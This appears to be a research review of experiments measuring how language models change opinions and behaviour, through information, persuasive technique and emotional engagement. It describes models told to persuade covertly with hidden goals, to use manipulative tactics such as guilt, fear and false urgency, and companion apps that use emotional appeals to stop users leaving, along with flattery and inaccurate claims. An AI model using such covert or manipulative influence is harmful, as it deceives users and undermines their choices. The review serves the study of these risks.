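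## How much of a model's influence comes from the information it gives?

Several large experiments suggest that language models change people's opinions mostly by giving them a lot of information. One version of this idea, the claim-density account, is that a model has more influence when it makes more fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Most of the evidence concerns what people say they believe. It may not carry over to what they do, since the 2026 experiments on political action found that information did not drive the effect.

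### More claims, more influence

The main evidence for the claim-density account comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Its three survey experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with a position on one of 707 political issues. Most then chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for that position, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

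The researchers also randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. One told it to present many facts and evidence. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing. A basic instruction told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Models with the information instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for the basic one. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

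Instructions that led to more claims tended to change opinions more. The correlation was 0.76, but its uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.99 is consistent with anything from a very weak relationship to a nearly perfect one. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of opinion change, with a range of 0.23 to 0.38.

Keen users shouldn't distort these figures, because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the instructions at random and compared the average for each instruction rather than individual conversations.

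### Did the claims cause the change?

The instructions are a valid instrument for the number of claims only if they have no other effect that matters, and they probably have some. A model told to present evidence may tell fewer stories, and one that follows the deep canvassing instruction spends its first turns asking questions, which leaves less time to argue. The figure of 0.30 points per claim comes from comparing whole styles of conversation and attributing the entire difference to the claims.

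Another part of the study allows a rough check. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a participant's opinion most, then had chatbots generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the best prediction. Among the open models they tested, this raised influence by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the increase must have come from something else about the selected replies, such as better arguments or better-chosen facts.

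Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in influence across all their experimental conditions, and 75% among models that had gone through their developers' own training. These figures measure how well claim density accounts for differences in influence between conditions, not what share of the influence comes from information. Suppose every model had the same friendly tone, and this added 5 points of influence in every condition. The tone would be responsible for much of the influence but would explain none of the variation, because it was the same in every condition.

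A different calculation gives a much lower figure. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved opinions by 9.4 points. If every claim, including the first, added 0.30 points, the claims would account for 1.7 points, or 18% of the effect. This is probably too low, because the first few claims may matter more than later ones, and because the count leaves out reasons that nobody could fact-check, which are also part of the information pathway. The gap between 18% and 75% leaves the size of the pathway largely unsettled, but the study gives good evidence that asking a model to give information makes it more persuasive.

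### Many of the claims were false

A language model with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in the study on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. 81% of claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

Accuracy was lower where influence was higher. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the information instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Selecting the most persuasive replies also lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

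The falsehoods may be a side effect of making so many claims. Telling one model to use made-up information did not significantly change its influence, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found no sign, across all conditions, that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones. A developer could therefore try to correct a model's false claims without expecting it to become much less persuasive.

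### Models against expert persuaders

If models persuade by giving a lot of information, they should have an advantage over people, who can't type as fast or recall as many facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 people in four experiments, three of them on political opinions. The models were given the information instruction. They beat random members of the public by 8.2 points on a 100-point agreement scale, professional fundraisers by 5.9 points, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points.

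The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practice against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They still finished 4.1 points behind it.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies closed the gap with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. A constrained version wrote about 55 words and took about 92 seconds, like the debaters. This cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its influence by 4.2 points.

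The constraint changed the length and speed of replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Short replies leave less room for explanation, and slow ones give people more time to think of objections. Participants' ratings give some support to the information pathway. Under the constraint, ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 or 7.

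Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in influence, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. In a model of individual conversations that adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining gap between AI and human persuaders was small and could have been zero. But the number of claims was not randomized, so this adjustment could be confounded, as is common in mediation analyses.

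One comparison in the study fits the claim-density account poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters made better use of each claim, or something else about them offset their smaller number of claims.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by having participants choose how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children after talking about the charity with a model or a professional fundraiser. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The model raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a control chat, while the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. This doesn't show that the facts were responsible, because the researchers didn't test a version without them. Participants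 also rated the model above the fundraisers on every persuasive strategy in the survey, including emotional ones.

Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What happens without the facts?

An ablation gives more direct evidence than a correlation between claims and influence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory over three rounds of chat, and participants rated their confidence again. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose average starting confidence was about 82. The results below are for the versions that most directly changed what the model wrote.

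| Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade, using evidence (baseline) | 26.2 | 10.9 points |
| Inform, without trying to persuade | 33.2 | 11.6 points |
| Persuade as briefly as possible | 17.7 | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | 7.1 | 3.8 points |

Removing the facts reduced the effect by about two thirds. A model that only tried to inform had as large an effect as one that tried to persuade, so trying to persuade seems to have added little. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, or presenting the chat as a debate, made no detectable difference.

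The ablation instruction ruled out reasoning, alternative explanations and critical thinking as well as evidence. This makes the ablation a poor test of facts alone but a fairly good test of the information pathway, which includes reasons. It didn't remove the pathway completely, because the model still told participants that the theory was false, and some may have simply believed it.

The no-facts version also contained more stories, an increase of 1.8 standard deviations, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The ablation underestimates the facts' effect if the stories helped to persuade people, and overestimates it if they annoyed people who wanted evidence.

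The size of the loss is uncertain too. The estimated difference from the baseline was 7.2 points, with a range of 2.8 to 11.4, or about a quarter of the baseline effect to all of it. The comparisons that showed no difference could reliably detect a loss only if it was at least about 53% to 63% of the baseline effect, so they could easily have missed an ingredient responsible for a third of the influence.

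Costello and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, and its results show why the ablation is the better evidence. They scored the AI model's first message on five kinds of strategy and estimated how much of the loss in the no-facts version passed through each. The indirect effects added up to a loss of 16.0 points, about twice the total loss of 8.1 points in that analysis. The direct effect was therefore a gain of 7.9 points, which would mean that banning facts had some other large benefit. More likely, the analysis extrapolated a pattern from ordinary conversations to very unusual ones, since the no-facts messages scored 2.3 standard deviations below the baseline on facts and evidence.

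### Is it the amount of information or its relevance?

The brief version is a problem for the claim-density account. It made about a third fewer claims than the baseline and used half as many words, but belief fell slightly more than it did with the baseline. At the levers study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, making 8.5 fewer claims should have made the drop in belief about 2.6 points smaller. The uncertainty range in the conspiracy experiment runs from 1.5 points worse than the baseline to 6.9 points better, which excludes a difference that large.

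A second experiment, with 903 participants and a newer model, replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the participant's own reasons for believing the theory. The message contained about 19 claims, compared with 44 in the full conversation, and had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a range of 58% to 101%. In the levers study, a single 200-word message had about 70% of the effect of a conversation.

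These results don't rule out an effect of the number of claims, because each additional claim may add less than the last. Suppose that each halving of the number of claims reduces the AI's influence by the same amount. In the comparison with experts, cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its influence by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per halving. At that rate, going from 44 claims to 19 should reduce it by about 3.1 points, and the single message lost 2.8. The brief version should lose 1.5 points at the same rate, which is at the edge of the range consistent with its results. The studies used different topics and counted claims differently, so the agreement may be partly luck.

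Other evidence from the conspiracy experiments suggests that relevance matters more than the number of claims. Across 1,963 conversations, the number of specific factual claims was unrelated to how much participants' beliefs changed. Beliefs changed more in conversations where a larger share of the claims were logical, such as the claim that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. In the baseline version, the model's first messages contained fewer claims when they scored higher for rebutting the participant's own case. These are all correlations, and the model may have written more when it faced a harder case.

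In their comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways that making more claims could increase influence. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. The second possibility would explain why a tailored message can be so influential with fewer claims, since it can use the argument that a generic list might include only by chance.

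The third possibility matters most for a safety evaluation. If a long list of claims works as a cue, then some influence that looks informational is closer to persuasive technique. An experimenter could test this by holding the number of claims fixed and varying whether they address the user's own reasons, then adding true but irrelevant claims in another condition. If the irrelevant claims also changed people's minds, the length of the list would explain part of the effect. None of these studies ran that experiment.

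### When the information is wrong

In the comparison with experts, participants mostly couldn't tell good information from bad, which makes influence through information more worrying. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied to them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested this by deciding in advance whether an assistant would argue for the right answer. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant. For the first four, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

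In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% adopted the assistant's answer if it had always been right before, and 61% did so if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, participants got no such feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%, so whether the assistant had been right or wrong in the four earlier conversations made almost no difference.

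Participants felt least sure about those last questions, so they had little reason to keep their answers. A third experiment, with 420 students, used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some participants talked with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line message stating its answer.

| Participants who switched to the wrong answer | Assistant was right before | Assistant was wrong before |
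|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The information pathway includes both taking the model's word for something and accepting its reasons, and the one-line message helps to separate the two. Overall, 17% of participants switched after the one-line message, which gave only the answer, and 42% switched after a conversation. Trust in the assistant's word alone therefore explains some of the influence, but the conversation added another 25 percentage points. That increase is not a clean estimate of the effect of reasons, because the conversation also added fluent writing, flattery and time.

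Arguing for the truth gave models some advantage, but only when people were already confident. Pooling data from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when participants were 90% sure of their own answer, models arguing for the truth succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than models arguing for a falsehood. When participants were 50% sure, the advantage was about 1 point. People usually consult an assistant about things they don't know, which is where arguing for the truth seems to help least.

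These experiments probably overstate how easily a model could mislead people about something important. Participants earned nothing for being right, had no emotional stake in the questions, and chose between only two answers. The experiments also measured beliefs immediately after each conversation. Someone deciding whether to stop taking heart medicine would presumably check the model's claims more carefully.

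The transcripts also suggest that information was not the only influence. Jones and colleagues labeled the strategies in each conversation and found that flattery predicted success, while mathematical arguments and appeals to scientific principles did not. This held even when the flattery came in the assistant's first message and the analysis adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. However, the study did not randomize flattery, so the model may have been more complimentary toward people who already seemed willing to agree.

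## How much of a model's influence comes from persuasive technique?

Information seems to be the main pathway when a model changes people's opinions, but not when it changes what they do. In experiments on petitions and shopping, models had more influence when they could also use techniques such as asking for small commitments or playing down the alternatives. It is still hard to say how much of the influence came from those techniques.

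### Getting people to sign a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants chatted with a model for about seven minutes and could then use their own name and email address to sign a real petition on a topic such as child poverty or facial recognition. The model was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim, except in the control group, where it discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

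The second experiment also randomly gave the model one of eight strategies. These are the three that raised signing most and the one that raised it least:

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Any mix of the other seven strategies | 23.7 points |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Ask for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 points |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 points |

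The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition, but it was the worst at getting people to sign, trailing the combined strategy by 7.5 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on a difference between two strategies is at most about 4.4 points, so this gap is probably real. The differences among the top three strategies could easily be due to chance.

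These results don't show that technique caused 7.5 of the 23.7 points and information caused the other 16.2. The model was trying to get a signature under every strategy, and a request from a friendly conversation partner may be enough to make some people sign. The experiment had no condition in which the model simply asked, so it can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of the facts.

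Facts about the issue raised signing by about 12 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second, so some of the increase in the overall effect probably came from the newer models or the different petitions. The higher overall effect therefore isn't clear evidence for the new strategies either.

### Do changes of mind predict actions?

The petition experiments provided no evidence that the conversations that changed the most minds also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These results don't support measuring only attitudes, even though behavior is harder to measure.

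These correlations are very imprecise because they compare so few conditions. A standard way to get a rough 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to another scale, add and subtract a margin that depends on the number of conditions n, and convert the results back:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3).

For r = 0.05 and n = 15, z is 0.05 and the margin is 0.57. The interval for z runs from −0.52 to 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.47 and 0.55. The same calculation for the second experiment gives a range of −0.60 to 0.79.

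The results therefore rule out a near-perfect relationship but not a useful one. A correlation of 0.55 would mean effects on attitudes explained about 30% of the variation in effects on signing. Chance errors also push the measured correlation toward zero. Each condition in the first experiment had about 430 people, so its estimated effect on signing could have a standard error of up to 2.4 points. If the true effects varied between conditions with a standard deviation of 2 points, errors of that size would shrink a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.4.

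The correlations also describe differences between conditions rather than between individual people. Two strategies could produce the same number of signatures but very different changes in average support, even if everyone who signed did so because the model had changed their mind.

There is better evidence that learning matters less for signing than for attitudes. In the first experiment, participants reported learning more in the conditions that changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87 (rough interval 0.65 to 0.96). The correlation between reported learning and the effect on signing was −0.15 (rough interval −0.62 to 0.39). The two intervals don't overlap, and the second experiment gave almost the same correlations. However, participants rated their own learning.

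### Persuasion and mobilization

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects a distinction from election research between persuading people who disagree and mobilizing those who already agree. Someone who thinks magnesium would help her sleep but has never bought any may need a reason to order it today, not another trial result. A question like "When will you next be at the checkout?" might give her one.

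The petition data fit this explanation. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the increase in signatures came mainly from people who did. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would miss much of the influence on existing supporters, whose opinions barely change.

But the pattern doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms. Supporters start closer to signing, so the same push could produce more signatures from them than from opponents, as in Fu and Slough's voting example. The analysis of supporters was also exploratory. The two-mechanism explanation is plausible mainly because it also accounts for why the issue facts did poorly, which a difference in starting points would not.

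Information can still affect behavior if it concerns the action itself. Explaining what a single signature or donation achieves, one of the eight strategies, raised signing more than facts about the issue did. The model that outperformed professional fundraisers in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues used the same strategy, although neither study included a version without such facts. The researchers no longer detected an effect when they offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later.

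### Steering people toward a book

Shopping experiments can randomize which product the model promotes, so that the product's own appeal doesn't explain the result. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

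| How participants found a book | Share choosing a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% |

Switching from search to neutral chat made little difference. Telling the model to persuade raised the share by 34.4 points while the interface and the order of the books stayed the same. The increase must therefore come from what the model wrote, including any effect its messages had on the rest of the conversation.

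The model's text included more than persuasive technique. The model used about 67 more words to describe each sponsored book than each of the others, and some of those words gave readers useful details about the plot or style. It also made claims about critics' or readers' reactions that nobody could check against the catalog. These details and claims belong to the information pathway.

The labels and warning lowered the share by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with them, only 40% of participants reported noticing any bias in the recommendations, compared with 22% without them.

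Persuasion clearly changed which book people picked, but its effect on how much they wanted a book is less clear. At the end, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. 38% kept it after talking with the persuading model and 30% after the neutral chat, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues argue that the model created genuine conviction, since people would otherwise have given up the sponsored books more often. Another explanation is that readers lost very little by being steered from one title to another, because the catalog came from lists of the decade's best books. A store would also need to separate brand choice from demand, because a model that sways customers between two brands of magnesium may not sell any more magnesium overall.

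### Splitting the effect between techniques

Salvi and colleagues also used mediation analysis to study why the model had less influence when it was instructed to hide its intent. That instruction is the treatment, and the total effect is the difference between open and covert persuasion, 61.2 − 40.7 = 20.5 points. The mediators are 11 techniques, six that promote a book and five that discourage readers from one.

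Three language models labeled every book description, and a technique counted only if all three found it. For each conversation, the researchers then calculated how much more often the model used the technique in favor of sponsored books. For example, if it warned about 60% of the other books and 10% of the sponsored ones, the gap for warnings was 50 percentage points.

The analysis multiplies two numbers for each technique, as in the older regression method. One is how much the gap shrank when the model had to be covert. The other is how much more often people chose a sponsored book when the gap was 100 points instead of zero, among conversations with the same instructions and model and the same use of the other techniques. For the three techniques with a statistically significant association, the published figures give roughly these results:

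| Technique | Gap, open | Gap, covert | Increase in choices for a full gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving warnings about other books | 55 | 38 | 20.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Describing other books flatly | 42 | 8 | 18.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Linking sponsored books to the reader's tastes | 65 | 33 | 11.8 points | 3.8 points |

For flat descriptions, the gap shrank by 34 points, which contributes 0.34 × 18.9 = 6.4 points. The three contributions add up to 13.8 points. The other eight techniques together subtract about 2 points, which gives the published indirect effect of 11.8 points (uncertainty range 5.9 to 17.6), or 57% of the total effect.

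The two techniques with the strongest associations make the alternatives look worse rather than praising the sponsored book. The analysis can't show whether praise had an effect, because the openly persuading model used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books in almost every conversation, leaving too few conversations without them to compare.

The researchers then added six measures of wording, such as the number of words and how confident the text sounded. Only 1.7 of the 20.5 points remained unexplained (1.5 in the supplementary table). Salvi and colleagues conclude that the measured features account for over 90% of the effect. The estimate is much less certain than that conclusion suggests, because after the adjustment covert persuasion could be anywhere from 12.7 points less effective to 9.6 points more effective than open persuasion.

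### Why the techniques may not be the cause

Salvi and colleagues call these results associations because the model chose its techniques in response to each reader. If a reader asks for "something good for a long flight", the model can easily claim that a sponsored thriller suits her and that the other books are too slow, but she might have accepted almost any suggestion anyway. A reader who wants a particular kind of Norwegian crime novel gives the model less opportunity to use either technique and is harder to steer. The vagueness of the request is therefore a confounder, like keenness in the store's experiment.

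An ablation that removed the warnings about other books would directly test the technique with the strongest association.

Treating the small remainder as evidence for persuasive technique is also a problem, because open and covert persuasion differ only in what the model writes. A complete description of its replies should therefore explain the whole effect, whichever pathway was responsible. For example, a longer description can be more enthusiastic or contain more information, so adding word count to the analysis reduces the unexplained part without showing which of these mattered.

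The 57% also applies only to the difference between open and covert persuasion. The mediation analysis left out the neutral chats, so it doesn't show how much techniques contributed to the 34.4-point difference between the persuading model and the neutral one.

Even the 20.5-point difference is slightly less certain than it would be if the researchers had randomly assigned participants to open or covert persuasion. Instead, they tested open persuasion in January 2026 and covert persuasion in February. Both groups came from the same recruitment service and met the same criteria, so the groups themselves are unlikely to differ greatly.

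### Counting manipulative tactics

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it influences people. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investing and health.

The study compared three groups. The first talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The second talked to a model that had the goal but no prescribed tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The third read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a model.

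To count tactics, another language model checked every reply in the policy experiments for eight of them:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or disparaging an outside group
- raising doubts about other people or institutions
- raising doubts about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model told to use the tactics used at least one in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a goal.

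Participants reported their beliefs by rating their position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those who began on the opposite side from the model counted as influenced if they crossed the midpoint. Those who began neutral or on the model's side counted as influenced if they moved at least halfway from their starting position to the model's end of the scale.

The researchers measured behavior in two ways in each domain. Participants could make a free commitment, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also donate their bonus payment, invest it in the strategy they had chosen, or spend it on a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know this until the end.

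These are the results for public policy, calculated from the published counts:

| Public policy experiments | Told to use tactics | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | not counted |
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Participants who signed | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Participants who donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The model told to use persuasive tactics used them more than three times as often but had almost the same influence. Signing was 1.5 points higher, with a margin of error of about 3.9 points, so the extra tactics could have raised signing by up to about 5 points or lowered it by up to about 2.

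The signing figures also depend partly on beliefs. The researchers offered each participant a petition that matched their final position, and counted a signature only if it supported the model's goal. Changing someone's mind could therefore add a signature to the count without making that person any more willing to sign petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues instead offered participants in their experiments an assigned petition, whether or not they agreed with it.

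### Why more tactics didn't mean more influence

One possible reason is that some tactics put people off. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged a group or raised doubts about institutions. A simple count of tactics weights all of these equally. None of the tactics was significantly associated with behavior.

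These associations have the same weakness as the ones in the book experiment. A model may use guilt because a user is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Random assignment avoids this problem in the comparison between the two models, but their instructions differed in more than the number of tactics. Only the model without the tactics was told to avoid deception. An appeal to fear may also leave less room for facts in a reply.

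Errors in the labels also make the associations harder to detect. The language model's tactic labels matched experts' labels on 95% of clear examples, but matched human labels on only 57% of a harder set made up mostly of borderline cases. Human judges also disagreed about these cases, so some of the mismatch comes from the definitions.

The result also varied by domain. In the health experiments, 55% of participants who preferred the other supplement switched after talking with the model told to use tactics, compared with 41% for the model given only a goal and 46% for the cards. In the investing experiments, the model told to use tactics was better at strengthening existing preferences (49% against 42%). The researchers didn't count tactics in either domain, so these differences may have come from the tactics or from something else in the instructions.

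The eight tactics also leave out much of what this report calls persuasive technique, including selective emphasis, flat descriptions of the alternatives, and asking for a small commitment first. A shopping assistant could use every technique that stood out in the book experiment and still score zero. Several of the listed tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, work mainly through the user's feelings.

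A reliable count of tactics would let a developer test a model before release without recruiting participants. But when the researchers replaced participants with simulated users, the share of replies containing tactics rose to 64.5% for the model told to use them and 22.3% for the one given only a goal. Counts from simulated conversations may therefore be a poor guide to how often real users encounter these tactics, as well as to whether they work.

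### When nobody tells the model to persuade

In all of these experiments, the models with the most influence had instructions to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) instead examined which techniques models use in simulated everyday conversations. The models relied mostly on information, while people answering the same questions on Reddit appealed more to emotion. When told to be persuasive, the models used even more information-based techniques and largely stopped encouraging users to reflect. The study measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether this changed users' behavior.

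Some techniques are so common that their effects are hard to study without an ablation. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, models reframed the issue in 98% of conversations and validated the user's views or feelings in at least 94%. The study found no association between sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and changes in opinion, whereas Jones and colleagues had found that flattery predicted success. Neither study randomized the behavior, so the results may differ because the models were flattering different kinds of people.

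Effects measured in paid conversations may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, where people choose their own topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people an assistant that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income when the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The difference came mainly from exposure rather than technique, since 40% of the people with the covert assistant never had a conversation in which it mentioned the policy.

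## How much of a model's influence comes from emotional engagement?

Experiments show that a model can change how users feel, but they give much weaker evidence that those feelings then change what users do. None of the studies below measured what share of a model's influence on behavior is emotional. In the studies that come closest, the effect of feelings is hard to separate from the effect of information.

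### Setting the dose of friendliness

Attachment to an assistant may take weeks to form, so one conversation in a survey is a poor test of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. In one, 2,028 people signed up to chat with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

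The treatment was how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, or showing a personal interest. The researchers set this with a steering vector. They first generated about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that kept its distance. They then searched for a list of numbers that made the friendlier reply more likely when added to the model's internal activity, and the distant reply more likely when subtracted. During the experiment, the software adjusted the model as follows:

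New activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda), or dose, sets how relationship-seeking the model is. Each participant got one of five versions, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At zero the model behaves as usual, and at negative values it is colder and more formal. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as this one at λ = 0.28.

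Kirk and colleagues checked whether the vector changed anything else. In a separate study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the vector's strength increased, with no clear trend in its coherence. On most of 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities, the steered model stayed within 2% to 5% of its usual score. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, the steered model barely changed, while models given only written instructions to be friendly or distant changed a lot.

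Sycophancy was the exception, with the model's score on a sycophancy test rising from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The main experiments used a narrower range of doses, so sycophancy presumably changed less in them. Even so, participants with a friendlier version probably also heard more often that they were right, which may account for some of the effects.

### What four weeks of conversation changed

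The main comparison is between the two relationship-seeking versions and the two relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the four weeks or measured at the end.

| Rating on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference between friendly and distant versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (could be zero) |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
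| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The friendly versions' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as people tired of the friendly versions and came to like the distant ones more. Sadness at the end of the week, which the researchers call separation distress, rose in every group, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from addiction research in which people "want" something more while "liking" it less. But distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so the rise may not reflect steadily growing attachment.

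Engagement and attachment peaked at a friendliness dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Comparing only the usual model with the friendliest version would therefore have underestimated the effect of a moderate dose.

The friendly versions did not detectably improve users' mental health or social lives. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a range of −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small effects. Every group talked with a model, so this comparison can't show whether doing so helped or harmed people. A trial by OpenAI and MIT, covered in the section on usage logs, also tracked users' wellbeing over time.

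### From feelings to behavior

Because the researchers assigned the doses at random, there is good evidence that steering caused the differences in feelings. The equal helpfulness ratings also suggest that participants' attachment didn't come from thinking the friendly versions gave better information. These results establish the part of the emotional pathway from the model's conduct to the user's feelings, but the part from feelings to behavior is much less certain.

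The experiment's one direct measure of behavior was whether participants stayed at the end, unpaid, to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The rate was highest with a moderately friendly version but also high with the coldest one, so on average the friendly and distant versions did not differ significantly. Participants also had weekly conversations about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, which would be a better test of influence, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

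In the study, people with more separation distress were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future (coefficient about 0.5). If that coefficient is in points on the two scales, the older regression method gives an indirect effect of 6.0 × 0.5 = 3 points, about half of the 5.8-point increase. But lonely people may both miss the conversations more and want more of them, whichever version they had. Loneliness would then be a confounder, and the true indirect effect could be much smaller.

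An experiment could separate attachment from the immediate effect of a friendly tone. Suppose the online store gave half of its users a friendly assistant for a month and the other half a distant one, then had the same neutral assistant recommend magnesium to everyone. Any difference in purchases would come from lasting effects of the first month. Those effects could still include beliefs as well as feelings, since a user may have concluded that the friendly assistant was more honest.

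### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured behavior directly, though only for a few minutes. They first had a language model play a user who chatted briefly with each of six companion apps and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, while the sixth, a wellness app, never used one.

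They then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a farewell message, and software randomly chose one of six replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 16 | 0.2 |
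| Says it wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user is leaving without answering | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 |

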